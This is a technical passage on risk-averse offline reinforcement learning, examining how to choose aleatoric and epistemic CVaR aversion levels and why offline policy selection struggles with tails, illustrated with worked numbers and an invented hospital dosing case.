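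Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, work out the size of the outer penalty for a nested measure that is neutral about chance. Their agent applies CVaR at every step to the uncertain probabilities of moving between states. With plenty of data, the penalty at each state is approximately

γ × k(α_E) × (standard deviation of the next state's value) / √(number of observations).

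The observations are of the action the policy takes in that state. The discounted penalties add up over all future steps. Suppose the next state's value has a standard deviation of 5 everywhere, the discount factor is 0.99 and the outer level is 0.1. With 100 observations per state, the penalty is 0.87 at each step and about 87 in total. With 10,000, the total is 8.7. The penalty shrinks as data accumulate, so the designer does not have to relax the outer level as the agent learns.

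The formula also lets us work out how often the penalised estimate falls below the truth at a given outer level. Estimates contain random errors, so a penalised estimate can still be too high if the data happen to be favourable. Wang and Zhou show that the one-step error is approximately normal and that the penalty equals its average shortfall. For a single step, therefore, the penalised estimate is below the truth about 79 per cent of the time at an outer level of 0.5 and about 96 per cent at 0.1.

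Wang and Zhou use this property for an agent that keeps collecting data and recomputes its policy as it learns. Their theorem assumes that the number of observations of each action the policy takes grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. An agent that gathers data with its own policy can meet this condition, but a fixed log may not. A larger log does not reduce the penalty for an action it never contains, just as more adult records do not reduce the uncertainty about children. The outer level therefore still matters for that action.

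## What a second aversion level adds to the cost of tuning

A designer who wants two aversion levels has to find values for both. 1R2R has only one, but its paper gives a good idea of the work involved because it lists the settings tried and the ones chosen.

### What one level already costs

For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues tried simulated runs of one and five steps, each with CVaR levels of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. They kept whichever of the six combinations performed best in the real environment. One training run took 16 to 24 hours on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card.

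Across the 26 datasets, they chose 0.9 for 15, 0.7 for seven and 0.5 for four. These are the levels for two of the robots, with and without the artificial wind:

| Robot and wind | Medium | Medium-Replay | Medium-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, none | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hopping, moderate | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hopping, strong | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Walking, none | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Walking, moderate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
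| Walking, strong | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Within each row, the robot, wind and objective are the same and only the log differs, yet the best aversion level varies from log to log in every row. Stronger wind does not consistently require more caution either. The level evidently has to compensate for weaknesses in what the algorithm learns from each log, so designers cannot set it from their attitude to risk alone.

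Noise probably explains only a small part of this variation. Rigter and colleagues ran the same search with the Wang measure, at η = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.75. For normal rewards, these settings are close to the three CVaR levels, whose penalty factors are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The Wang search selected the same run length as the CVaR search for all 26 datasets and the corresponding level for 22. If the two searches used separate training runs, chance would rarely produce so much agreement.

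### From 6 settings to 18

A composite version of 1R2R with three inner levels, three outer levels and the same two run lengths would have 18 settings instead of 6. As an illustration, suppose the designer trains each setting five times, the number of runs behind each of 1R2R's published scores. The table also includes two cheaper searches:

| Search | Settings tried | Training runs | Machine-hours per dataset |
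|---|---|---|---|
| One level, all settings | 6 | 30 | 480–720 |
| Two levels, all settings | 18 | 90 | 1,440–2,160 |
| Two levels, one after the other | 8 | 40 | 640–960 |
| Two levels, one run each, then four more for the best six | 18 | 42 | 672–1,008 |

The full search over all 26 datasets would take 1.4 to 2.1 years on one machine with one aversion level, and 4.3 to 6.4 years with two. Newer hardware would shorten every run but would not change the ratio. Each composite run might also take longer, because the inner stage needs more simulated next states than 1R2R uses.

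Tuning one level after the other is risky because the effect of one can depend on the other. In the earlier two-model example, inner levels of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 all give a score of −3 when the outer level is 0.5, so a designer who starts with that outer level picks an inner level arbitrarily. The inner level affects the score at an outer level of 0.9, but the designer never goes back to tune it. Starting with one run for each pair of levels avoids this problem, but an unlucky first run can eliminate a good pair.

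The designer can avoid the extra tuning by fixing one level in advance, for instance by setting the inner level according to how much they mind chance. This is easier with static risk than with the stepwise risk in 1R2R. In the noisy tasks, the best stepwise levels ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the objective was CVaR at 0.1 over whole episodes.

### Pairs of levels that the data cannot tell apart

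Some of the extra settings may be duplicates. In the normal case, the composite penalty is k(α_A)σ_A + k(α_E)σ_E. Suppose the two uncertainties rise and fall together across actions, so that σ_A is always c times σ_E. The penalty is then

(c × k(α_A) + k(α_E)) × σ_E,

and only the sum in brackets affects the ranking of actions. For c = 1, this sum is:

| Inner level | Outer level 0.9 | Outer level 0.7 | Outer level 0.5 |
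|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.60 |

The nine pairs give only five different penalties. Three of the pairs, including the one with both levels at 0.7, give a penalty of 0.99, so each action gets practically the same score under all three. No amount of testing on such actions would show which of the three is best.

This is also a problem when the two uncertainties are nearly equal. Swapping an inner level of 0.5 and an outer level of 0.9 changes an action's score by 0.60 times the difference between σ_A and σ_E. If the difference is 0.2, the score changes by 0.12, which matters only when two actions are almost tied.

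The choice among the three tied pairs can still matter later. Suppose the designer picks one at random, and the policy is then applied to the noisy but well-understood action from earlier sections, with σ_A = 4 and σ_E = 1. The penalty is 3.4 if the stricter level applies to chance, 2.5 if both levels are 0.7, and 1.6 if the stricter level applies to ignorance. To tell the pairs apart in advance, the designer has to test them on actions with different ratios of σ_A to σ_E.

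### More settings make a lucky winner more likely

The best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If all the settings are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors, the best score out of 6 is too high by 1.3 standard errors on average, and the best out of 18 by 1.8.

How much this matters depends on the task. For the walking robot in strong wind, trained on Medium data, 1R2R scored 19.4 on the worst tenth of episodes, with a standard deviation of 12.6 between its five training runs and therefore a standard error of 5.6. With errors of that size, the selected setting's score would be about 7 points too high after a search over 6 settings and 10 points too high after a search over 18. In the HIV task the standard deviation was only 0.5, so the bias would be less than half a point for either search.

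A composite method could therefore appear to beat a pooled one only because its designers tried more settings. They can remove this bias by retraining the winning setting with new random seeds and reporting only the new scores. Five new runs would take 80 to 120 hours.

If the settings really differ, a wider search also finds better ones. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation equal to one standard error of a five-run average. The setting with the best observed score is then truly better than the average setting by 0.90 standard errors when chosen from 6 settings, and by 1.29 when chosen from 18. Its observed lead over the average setting rises from 1.79 to 2.57 standard errors, so half of the apparent gain is real.

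The designer could instead use the 60 additional runs to repeat the original 6 settings, bringing each to 15 runs. The winner would then be better than average by 1.10 of the original standard errors, so the wider search does better in this case. The wider search does worse if the true scores have a standard deviation below about 0.54 standard errors. The calculation assumes that the 12 new settings are as varied as the first 6, which is not true of tied pairs.

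### Other settings change what a level does

The best level can depend on the length of the simulated runs. These are the numbers of datasets for which Rigter and colleagues chose each combination:

| Length of simulated runs | Level 0.9 | Level 0.7 | Level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| One step | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Longer runs were mostly paired with the mildest aversion level. This is plausible, because a longer run can take the policy further from the logged states, and the reweighting at each step has already shifted the next starting point towards bad outcomes. But the pattern may partly reflect differences between tasks. With wind, for example, five steps always worked best for the hopping robot and one step for the walking robot.

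Rigter and colleagues also tried a larger ensemble on the six noisy datasets for the walking robot, training 20 networks and keeping 15 instead of training 7 and keeping 5. The average score on the worst tenth of episodes fell from 28.5 to 23.6. They conclude that more computing power does not improve 1R2R by itself. However, they changed only the ensemble, so the test does not show how the larger one would perform at an aversion level chosen for it.

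The effect could be larger in a composite method with a strict outer level. At an outer level of 0.05, the worst member alone determines the score in both ensembles. If the members are independent draws from a normal belief distribution, the average penalty rises from 1.16σ_E with 5 members to 1.74σ_E with 15, so the larger ensemble makes the policy 50% more cautious about epistemic uncertainty. At an outer level of 0.5, the penalty rises only from 0.66σ_E to 0.76σ_E.

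The share of logged data in each training batch also affects how risk-averse 1R2R is, though less obviously. 1R2R reweights only the simulated half of the batch, so, as Rigter and colleagues note, it does not exactly solve the risk-averse Bellman equation. If the log and the simulation cover an action equally, the value estimate averages a risk-neutral target and a risk-averse one, which roughly halves the penalty. A level of 0.5 then has the effect of about 0.77. Actions outside the log receive the full penalty. By this reasoning, 1R2R already treats the two uncertainties somewhat differently, because the penalty is reduced mainly where data are plentiful and most of the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

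Removing the logged data also removes this dilution, and its loss may have contributed to the drop in scores described earlier. Rigter and colleagues suggest that real data help correct errors in the model, but again they did not choose new levels for the changed algorithm.

Testing all 18 settings with two ensemble sizes and three shares of logged data would mean 108 combinations. Running each one five times on a single machine would take between 12 and 18 months per dataset.

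### Varying only the epistemic level

One way to limit the search is to stay neutral about chance and tune only the aversion to ignorance. Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control*, did this for a simulated chemical reactor. Their controller, GP–RL–MPC, plans a few steps ahead and uses a learned Gaussian process to estimate the costs after that. The Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation, which reflects how little relevant data it has. The controller adds κ times this standard deviation to the estimated cost, so it avoids the unknown when κ is positive and favours it when κ is negative.

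Li and Lee tried three values with five random seeds each. They measured the error in the reactor's output relative to a controller that ignored later costs:

| κ | Relative error, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.71 ± 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.54 ± 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.19 ± 0.03 |

The comparison favours κ = 3 for reasons unrelated to aversion. The controller improves over several rounds, and in the runs with κ = 3, but not in the others, Li and Lee rejected any new policy that increased the error. They also took each figure from the last round before the error first rose, which left out later improvements by the other two controllers. In one case, the neutral controller reached an error of 0.39 in the sixth round, below the averse controller's 0.47, but only after several setbacks.

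These results are therefore weak evidence about the best κ, and the search was too coarse to show whether κ = 1 would have worked better than κ = 3. For a normal belief, κ = 3 corresponds to an outer CVaR level of about 0.0035, which is far stricter than a small ensemble can represent. Rejecting bad policies also required trying each one on the simulated reactor, so the method as tested would not work with a fixed log.

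### Setting the allowance for model error automatically

The method that Yoo and Woo compared with 1R2R, called MR-IQN, needs no search for how much model error to allow for. It trains several critics, which are networks that each predict the distribution of total reward, and calculates the allowance from their disagreement:

1. Take the lowest mean and the largest standard deviation that any critic predicts.
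2. Combine all the critics' predictions into one distribution.
3. Measure how far each critic's distribution lies from the combined one, and use the largest squared distance as the allowance.
4. Among all distributions with the mean and standard deviation from the first step, consider those within the allowance of the most pessimistic critic's prediction. Score the action by the worst risk that any of them gives.

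When the critics agree, the allowance shrinks and the score moves closer to an ordinary risk measure. A second aversion level would otherwise have to make this adjustment.

Yoo and Woo report that MR-IQN reduces risk by 11.2 to 18.5 per cent compared with the best baseline, which is the same algorithm without the allowance. The comparison therefore isolates the allowance's effect. In a currency-trading simulation, the average over the worst half of outcomes rose from 454 to 557. The difference is 18.5 per cent of the new score, but that score varied by ±173 between training runs. With the Wang measure, the score rose from 1,308 to 1,640 and varied by only ±58. That difference is 20 per cent of the new score, which is above the range they report.

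The gains were smaller in stock trading, where the score rose from 30.9 to 31.2 with CVaR and from 55.6 to 58.6 with the Wang measure. In a drone simulation, the allowance reduced collisions from about 15 to 12 per cent of flights with CVaR and from 14 to 11 per cent with the Wang measure.

Yoo and Woo say their rule adds no new settings to tune, but the designer still has to choose the risk measure and its level, the number of critics, the weight on staying close to the logged actions, and the scale of the input features that help the critics fit sharp changes. Using the largest distance, rather than half or twice it, is also a choice about how cautious to be. The allowance also misses any error that the critics share, as an ensemble's disagreement does.

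### Adapting the level during learning

An agent that can still collect data could change its outer level as it learns. *DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) is risk-neutral about chance and chooses a CVaR level between 0.1 and 1 for the disagreement within an ensemble. After each step, the algorithm uses the past changes in the ensemble's predictions to find the level at which the risk score would have changed least in total, with a small random term added to encourage trying different levels.

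Choosing the epistemic aversion level that keeps the score most stable does not necessarily produce a good policy. When this rule is restated for rewards with a normal belief, an update that changes the mean by Δm and the standard deviation by Δσ_E changes the score by Δm − k(α_E)Δσ_E. If the mean rises while the uncertainty shrinks, both terms increase the score, so the most stable choice is k = 0 (neutrality). If the mean and the standard deviation rise by 0.2 and 0.4, the most stable choice is k = 0.5, or a level of about 0.7. The rule responds to the direction in which the estimates move and does not account for how much the designer minds ignorance.

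Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to reach a target among obstacles. TOP, an earlier method, also adapts its attitude to uncertainty, using changes in total reward as feedback. Each figure is a percentage of 500 test flights:

| Method | Success, few obstacles | Collisions, few obstacles | Success, many obstacles | Collisions, many obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
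| DRL-ORA with CVaR | 92 | 6 | 64 | 28 |
| TOP | 90 | 1 | 60 | 26 |
| Fixed level of 1 | 88 | 4 | 52 | 25 |
| Fixed level of 0.5 | 88 | 5 | 48 | 32 |

DRL-ORA reached the target most often but collided slightly more often than the neutral agent and TOP, so it improved the overall result without making the drone safer in the usual sense.

The fixed levels in this table apply to the predicted distribution of rewards, not to disagreement within an ensemble, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of adapting the outer level. Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a packing problem with no randomness, keeping their algorithm but fixing the outer level at 1. This version did worse early in training. They did not report the same test with stricter fixed levels, one of which might have matched the adaptive method.

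The designer must still set the strictest level allowed, the spacing between candidate levels, the size of the random term and the number of networks. The method also relies on new experience to change the ensemble's predictions. With a fixed log, the predictions would still change during training, but the changes would reflect how far the networks had fitted the old data, not what the agent had learned about unfamiliar actions.

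### One policy for many levels

A designer can also train one policy for a range of levels and choose a level later. Naver Labs, a robotics research group, describes a navigation policy, trained in a simulator of a wheeled robot, that takes the desired degree of caution as an input. Yoo, Park and Woo (2024), in *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to different risk measures. They report that their policy often does better than other methods when training requires exploration but the finished policy should be cautious.

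*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the approach to reduce rare harmful responses. During training, the program draws a CVaR level at random for each prompt, generates several responses at that level, and adjusts the model to improve the worst share of them. A small additional network translates the level into changes to the model's parameters. This method controlled caution more reliably than stating the level in the prompt. The resulting model performed about as well as models trained separately for individual levels.

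They also prove a bound on the error at levels the training skipped. Under their assumptions, the gap to the best achievable score at any level in the range is at most

ε + 2Lh,

where ε is the largest gap at the trained levels, h is the largest distance between neighbouring trained levels, and L limits how fast the scores change with the level. Halving the spacing halves the second term.

Liu and colleagues use a single aversion level. With two, training has to cover pairs of levels, so a grid from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 grows from 10 settings to 100. The program can draw pairs at random instead of training a separate policy for each, but each pair then gets less training.

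For the composite version of 1R2R, training one policy for each run length, with five repeats, would take 10 training runs instead of 90, although each might need to be longer. This reduces the computation needed for training, but the designer still has to compare the nine pairs of aversion levels for each run length. Rigter and colleagues compared them in the real environment, which a hospital with only patient records could not do.

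## Choosing the levels from logged data alone

Designers use offline learning where trials are costly or dangerous, yet researchers usually choose the settings of offline methods by running trials, as Rigter and colleagues did for 1R2R. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that in most papers in the field, researchers tune settings by checking each policy's performance in the environment, which defeats the purpose of learning offline. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) reports that many benchmarks still involve separate tuning for each dataset, and instead uses one configuration for each family of tasks.

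In some applications, policies can't be tested in trials. Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, use location records from a bus route in Chengdu to train a policy that briefly holds buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced. They choose between settings using the value that the trained network predicts, because testing bad policies on a real route would delay passengers. When the settings are aversion levels, the result of such a comparison is predictable.

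### Why a belief cannot choose its own levels

Suppose the designer trains one policy for each pair of levels and then compares the policies under the same belief. Write S(π; a, e) for the composite score of policy π under that belief, with inner level a and outer level e. Training with those levels means looking for the policy π* that maximises this score, so by definition

S(π*; a, e) ≥ S(π; a, e) for every policy π.

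If the designer compares the candidates at any pair of levels, the policy trained with that pair wins or ties, whatever the data. For example, the composite score at α_A = α_E = 1 is the expected reward under the belief, so the policy trained with both levels at 1 wins or ties when the designer compares by expected reward.

Three actions with normally distributed rewards show the pattern. The safe action has mean 10, σ_A = 1 and σ_E = 1. The noisy action has mean 11.5, σ_A = 4 and σ_E = 1. The poorly understood action has mean 12, σ_A = 1 and σ_E = 4.

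| Levels in training (α_A, α_E) | Action chosen | Score at (1, 1) | Score at (1, 0.1) | Score at (0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Poorly understood | 12.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| (1, 0.1) | Noisy | 11.5 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | Safe | 10.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |

In each column, the policy trained with that column's levels scores highest, so the comparison only reflects the attitude to risk that the designer built into it.

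Training rarely finds the exact maximum, so a policy trained with other levels can win because it was easier to train. Such a win reflects how well the training program worked, so it isn't evidence of how cautious the policy should be.

The belief can still help to translate levels from one form into another. For example, a designer may care about static CVaR over whole episodes while the algorithm applies its levels at every step. The designer can then simulate whole episodes under the belief to find the stepwise levels that come closest to the static ones, but has to supply the static levels.

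The comparison also cannot show that the belief is wrong, because the scores depend only on the policies and the belief. Two hospitals with the same belief would choose the same levels even if the belief was accurate at one and badly overconfident at the other. Correcting a miscalibrated belief requires evidence that was not used to form it.

### Other evidence in the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would perform from data that another policy collected. There are four main approaches.

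Importance weighting gives a logged episode more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the logging policy to take the same actions. The weight is the product, over all steps, of the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's probability. Suppose doctors chose between two treatments by tossing a coin at each of ten visits, and the new policy is deterministic. On average, only one episode in 1,024 matches the new policy at every visit, and the others get a weight of zero, so a log of 10,000 episodes contains about ten with nonzero weight.

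Fitted Q evaluation, or FQE, avoids these products by learning the new policy's value step by step:

1. Start with a guess at the value of every action in every state.
2. For each logged transition, add the reward to the discounted value of the next state, assuming that the new policy chooses the next action.
3. Train a network to predict these sums, use its predictions as the new guess, and return to step 2.

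A designer can also simulate the new policy in a separately trained model, but the usual way of choosing that model has a bias that matters for the inner level. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that designers often compare a next state drawn from the model with the one in the log. As in the training of Singh's robot model, this comparison favours a model with no randomness, in which aversion to chance would seem to have no benefit.

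Finally, the designer can check a value function's consistency on held-out transitions. On average, the value of a state should equal the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. But squaring the mismatch on each transition again penalises random variation in outcomes. Suppose a treatment leads with equal probability to recovery, worth 10, or to no change, worth 0. The true value before treatment is 5, so the squared mismatch is 25 at that step and 0 at the next, an average of 12.5. A wrong value function that also assigns 5 before treatment, but values recovery at 7.5 and no change at 2.5, has a squared mismatch of 6.25 at both steps, half the true function's average.

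| Evidence | Main assumptions | Settings it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Known logging probabilities; the log includes the new policy's actions | Few, such as a cap on the weights |
| Fitted Q evaluation | The log covers where the new policy goes; the network can represent its values | Network design, learning rate, length of training |
| Separately trained model | The model is accurate where the new policy goes | All the settings of the model |
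| Held-out transitions | The log covers where the new policy goes; one candidate value function is nearly right | Depends on how the method removes the bias |

All four come from the same log, so none of them can say much about actions that the log never contains.

### Why tails are harder to estimate

A policy trained with a strict inner level should do well in bad episodes, so average reward is the wrong test for it. But bad episodes are rare, and CVaR at level 0.1 from 200 episodes is the average of only the worst 20. If total rewards are normally distributed, the standard error of this CVaR estimate is about 1.9 times that of the ordinary average. Matching the precision of the ordinary average therefore takes 3.7 times as many episodes at level 0.1, and 21 times as many at level 0.01.

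Those figures are for direct trials of the policy. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, study estimates from logs. Their method first estimates the whole distribution of total reward, then computes any number of risk measures from it, an approach that *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) had introduced for single decisions. With importance weights w, the error in the distribution is roughly proportional to

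√(E[w²] / n),

where n is the number of logged episodes. They also prove that, with enough data, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In the coin-toss example with five visits instead of ten, E[w²] is 32, so 200 logged episodes are worth about six direct trials. The worst tenth of six trials is less than one episode.

An error in the distribution also has a larger effect on a stricter measure. For rewards that span a range D, the error in CVaR at level α can be as large as D/α times the largest error in the cumulative distribution. With 200 direct trials, the standard 95 per cent bound on that largest error is about 0.096. For rewards between 0 and 100, this guarantees only that CVaR at level 0.1 is within 96 points of the estimate, which rules out almost no possible values. Typical errors are far smaller, but a designer cannot count on small errors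 if the distribution has an unusual tail.

Huang and colleagues reduce the variance with a doubly robust estimator, which starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with weighted data. The estimator works best when the model is accurate, and it has little data to correct the prediction with if the log contains few matching episodes.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) comes closest to using two aversion levels without a belief. Its method covers single decisions with known logging probabilities. The user picks a risk measure, such as CVaR, and the method maximises a lower confidence bound on its value. The risk measure sets the aversion to chance, and the confidence level acts much like an outer level. Where the log never contains the policy's action, the method can assign it the worst possible reward, which favours policies close to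 the logged ones.

The two settings are linked, however, because the allowance for estimation error includes the factor D/α. Moving the CVaR level from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the allowance by five, even with the same data and confidence level. Wan and colleagues prove that the method's error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it does for average reward, but the factor 1/α remains. The user also has to choose both settings beforehand.

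### How well offline selection has worked

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, carried out the first large test. For each of several simulated control tasks, they trained 256 policies with different settings, ranked them from the log, and then ran each one for 100 episodes to find its true value. The values predicted during training were almost always too high. On the hardest tasks, with a simulated humanoid, the algorithm that looked best was the worst. Re-estimating the values with FQE removed much of this error, and Paine and colleagues concluded that offline selection was within reach.

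The overestimates were largest for the algorithm that did nothing to keep its policy near the logged actions. If milder outer aversion levels also lead to larger overestimates, ranking policies by estimated value will favour outer levels that are too mild.

FQE has its own settings, and Paine and colleagues left open how to choose them. In *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Jiang (2021) tried to avoid this problem with a tournament between value functions. For each pair of functions, their method groups states and actions so that both functions are nearly constant within each group, then averages the observed results in each group. This removes much of the chance variation that distorts the squared mismatch. On Atari games, the method sometimes needed only a twentieth as much data as FQE. It was weaker on tasks with continuous actions,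 so for those Zhang and Jiang combined it with other evaluators, including FQE.

There is a theoretical reason why no method works everywhere. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing the better of two policies is as hard as estimating how good either is. This is because a program that reliably chooses the better policy can also be used to estimate a policy's value. The program chooses between the policy and a known reward, which is then lowered if the program picked it and raised otherwise. Repeating this a few times gives a close estimate of the policy's value, so choosing cannot require much less data than estimating.

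The number of logged episodes needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as A^(H−1)/ε², where A is the number of actions, H the number of steps and ε the permitted error. With four actions, going from 5 steps to 10 multiplies this by 1,024. FQE can need far fewer episodes if the log covers what every candidate policy would do and the network can represent those policies' values. Coverage is harder to achieve when searching over outer levels, because the search deliberately includes policies that depart from the logged behavior.

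One experiment in the same paper is especially relevant to outer levels. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues used CQL to train 90 policies on Atari data, varying the training length and the strength of the penalty that keeps CQL's value estimates low outside the data. FQE ranked these policies poorly, even though the datasets were designed for offline learning.

### TOReL

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present TOReL, a method for tuning other offline algorithms without trials:

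1. Train an ensemble on the log. Choose its settings to make its errors and its disagreement both small and roughly equal.
2. Train a policy with each combination of the other algorithm's settings.
3. Run every policy in simulations with models drawn from the ensemble.
4. Keep the settings whose policy has the highest median total reward.

The median had a strong, statistically significant correlation with the true reward on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On the ten tasks where Fellows and colleagues also ran standard evaluators, TOReL had such a correlation on six, FQE on four, importance weighting and a doubly robust method on one each, and DualDICE on none.

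The study also compared TOReL with a program that tuned by testing policies in the environment. On four datasets, the program needed between 5,000 and 36,000 samples to match TOReL's choice, and on a fifth it failed to match it within its budget. The study did not repeat the training runs, because it already involved about 2,000 experiments.

A companion method, SOReL, also predicts how much reward its own policy will earn. Its average error was 120 on a simulated running robot, where FQE's was 470, and 70 on a hopping robot, where FQE's was 550. The figures for the running robot include only datasets on which the ensemble looked well calibrated. Fellows and colleagues collected these datasets themselves to cover a wide range of behaviour, which a hospital's records might not do.

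These results do not remove the circularity, because aversion levels change a program's goal. TOReL is useful for settings such as a learning rate, which affect how well the program learns but not its goal. If a composite method trained its policies on the same ensemble, choosing the highest median would favour nearly neutral levels, because the median equals the mean when total reward is distributed symmetrically. Fellows and colleagues note that the mean or a lower quantile would be equally valid and would reflect a different degree of conservatism. The designer therefore has to choose how conservative to be before the search starts. The median is also taken over models and outcomes together, so it cannot separate the two kinds of aversion.

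TOReL provides more independent evidence for algorithms that learn without a model, because the ensemble plays no part in training and candidate policies can't have learned to exploit its errors. ReBRAC, one such algorithm, was a particularly good match for TOReL. However, the ensemble learns from the same log as the policy and may have the same gaps.

The calibration check in the first step also needs to account for noise in the observed errors. If the noise has variance 16 and the average prediction has a squared error of 1, the observed squared error is 17. Unless the program subtracts the noise variance, matching disagreement to 17 would raise σ_E from about 1 to about 4.

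### Choosing the evaluator

An evaluator used to choose a learning algorithm's settings has settings of its own, which must also be chosen. Liu, Zhao and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and propose LSTD-Tournament, which adds few settings. It multiplies the mismatch on each transition by the value that another candidate function gives to the same state and action, then averages the products. Because the mismatches are not squared, random variation in them cancels out in the average.

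In the treatment example, the true value function has an average mismatch of zero in every state, so it scores zero. The wrong function puts recovery at 7.5 instead of 10, a mismatch of −2.5. Multiplying this mismatch by the true value of 10 and averaging over all transitions gives −6.25, so the tournament rejects the wrong function. The method did well in preliminary tests on a hopping robot.

LSTD-Tournament's guarantee weakens when the candidates are very similar, as candidates from neighbouring aversion levels would be. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) uses the differences between candidates as multipliers and proves guarantees that can hold even when candidates are nearly identical. Its method was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament on the hopping robot and about equally good on another benchmark. *Offline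 Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) finds that the best value of its method's main setting varies between environments, and treats choosing that value from the log as a separate problem.

Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, tested offline selection on data from a water treatment plant in Alberta. They built five models that generate realistic sensor readings by piecing together similar moments from the log. Each model left out a different block of data, and each setting received its worst rank across the five. This mostly recovered the right order of learning rates, while neural network models tended to break down after 50 to 100 simulated steps. The program being tuned predicted sensor readings but did not control the plant. Using the worst rank effectively sets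 a strict outer level, which Coblin and colleagues chose in advance.

None of these methods selects a pair of aversion levels. The tournaments estimate expected reward, and the methods that handle tails evaluate or optimise a risk measure that the user has already chosen. A designer could use the tail methods to check a policy's CVaR, but would have to choose the CVaR level first.

### Counting trials

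When some trials are possible, researchers can at least report how many they used. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes training one policy and deploying it untested from training several and testing them first. It finds that many papers take the second approach but rarely report how many test episodes they used.

Their remedy is to simulate the tuning process. They train 20 policies with settings drawn from a fixed range, pick eight at random, and use a program to choose which to test next. Each test is a single episode, and the program gives priority to policies that have a high average so far or have had few tests. Repeating this 500 times shows how good the chosen policy is after any number of episodes. No algorithm did consistently well across nine datasets. Outside the robot-walking tasks, the three model-based methods never ranked above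 sixth of ten.

More tests sometimes led to a worse choice. Some policies had a lower average than others but a higher best score, so a lucky episode could put them ahead. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. With a tail objective, the danger is a policy that usually does well but occasionally fails badly. If it fails in 5 per cent of episodes, ten tests have a 60 per cent chance of showing no failure.

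Other work tries to make better use of a limited number of trials. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, consider processes whose parts can be tested separately, and direct new tests to the parts that most affect the tail. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, judge evaluators by both the risk and the return of the policies they select for trials. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides trials between comparing policies and improving them, and reports that this works better than committing to one policy or splitting the trials equally.

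### Three procedures on one case

In this invented example, a hospital has an established dosing policy that lowers blood pressure by 10 points on average. A new policy, learned from the hospital's records, is predicted to lower it by 12 on average. σ_A is 4 for both policies. The ensemble's estimate of σ_E is 0.25 for the established policy and 1 for the new one, but both estimates are half what they should be. The hospital can choose its levels in three ways.

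**The hospital can set both levels from its stated preferences.** It decides how much it minds bad results for individual patients and how much it minds being wrong about the whole policy, then chooses an inner level of 0.5 and an outer level of 0.1. This requires no search or extra data, but it assumes the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

The hospital finds from held-out records that σ_E is too small by a factor of two, so it doubles σ_E before applying the same aversion levels.

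| Procedure | Established policy | New policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed levels, reported σ_E | 6.4 | 7.1 | New |
| Fixed levels, recalibrated σ_E | 5.9 | 5.3 | Established |

The hospital could run a few monitored trials, trying the new policy on ten patients with a doctor ready to intervene, and add the results to the recalibrated belief. This would reduce σ_E for the new policy from 2 to 1.07 and the outer penalty from 3.5 to 1.9. At the same aversion levels, the new policy would then be chosen if the ten patients' pressure fell by more than 10.6 points on average.

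The consequences depend on how good the new policy really is:

| True average of new policy | Fixed levels only | With recalibration | With ten trials | Chance of adopting new policy after trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2% |
| 12 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 87% |
| 14 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | over 99% |

The middle three columns give the average reduction for later patients. Under the recalibrated belief, the trials lead to an expected reduction of 12.0, the same as adopting the new policy at once, but they lower the chance of ending up with a policy worse than the established one from 16 per cent to about 2 per cent.

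Recalibration alone is the most cautious procedure here, but that depends on the numbers. If the predicted average had been 13, the new policy would have scored 6.3 and the hospital would have adopted it untested. The factor of two could also be far too small for doses not in the records.

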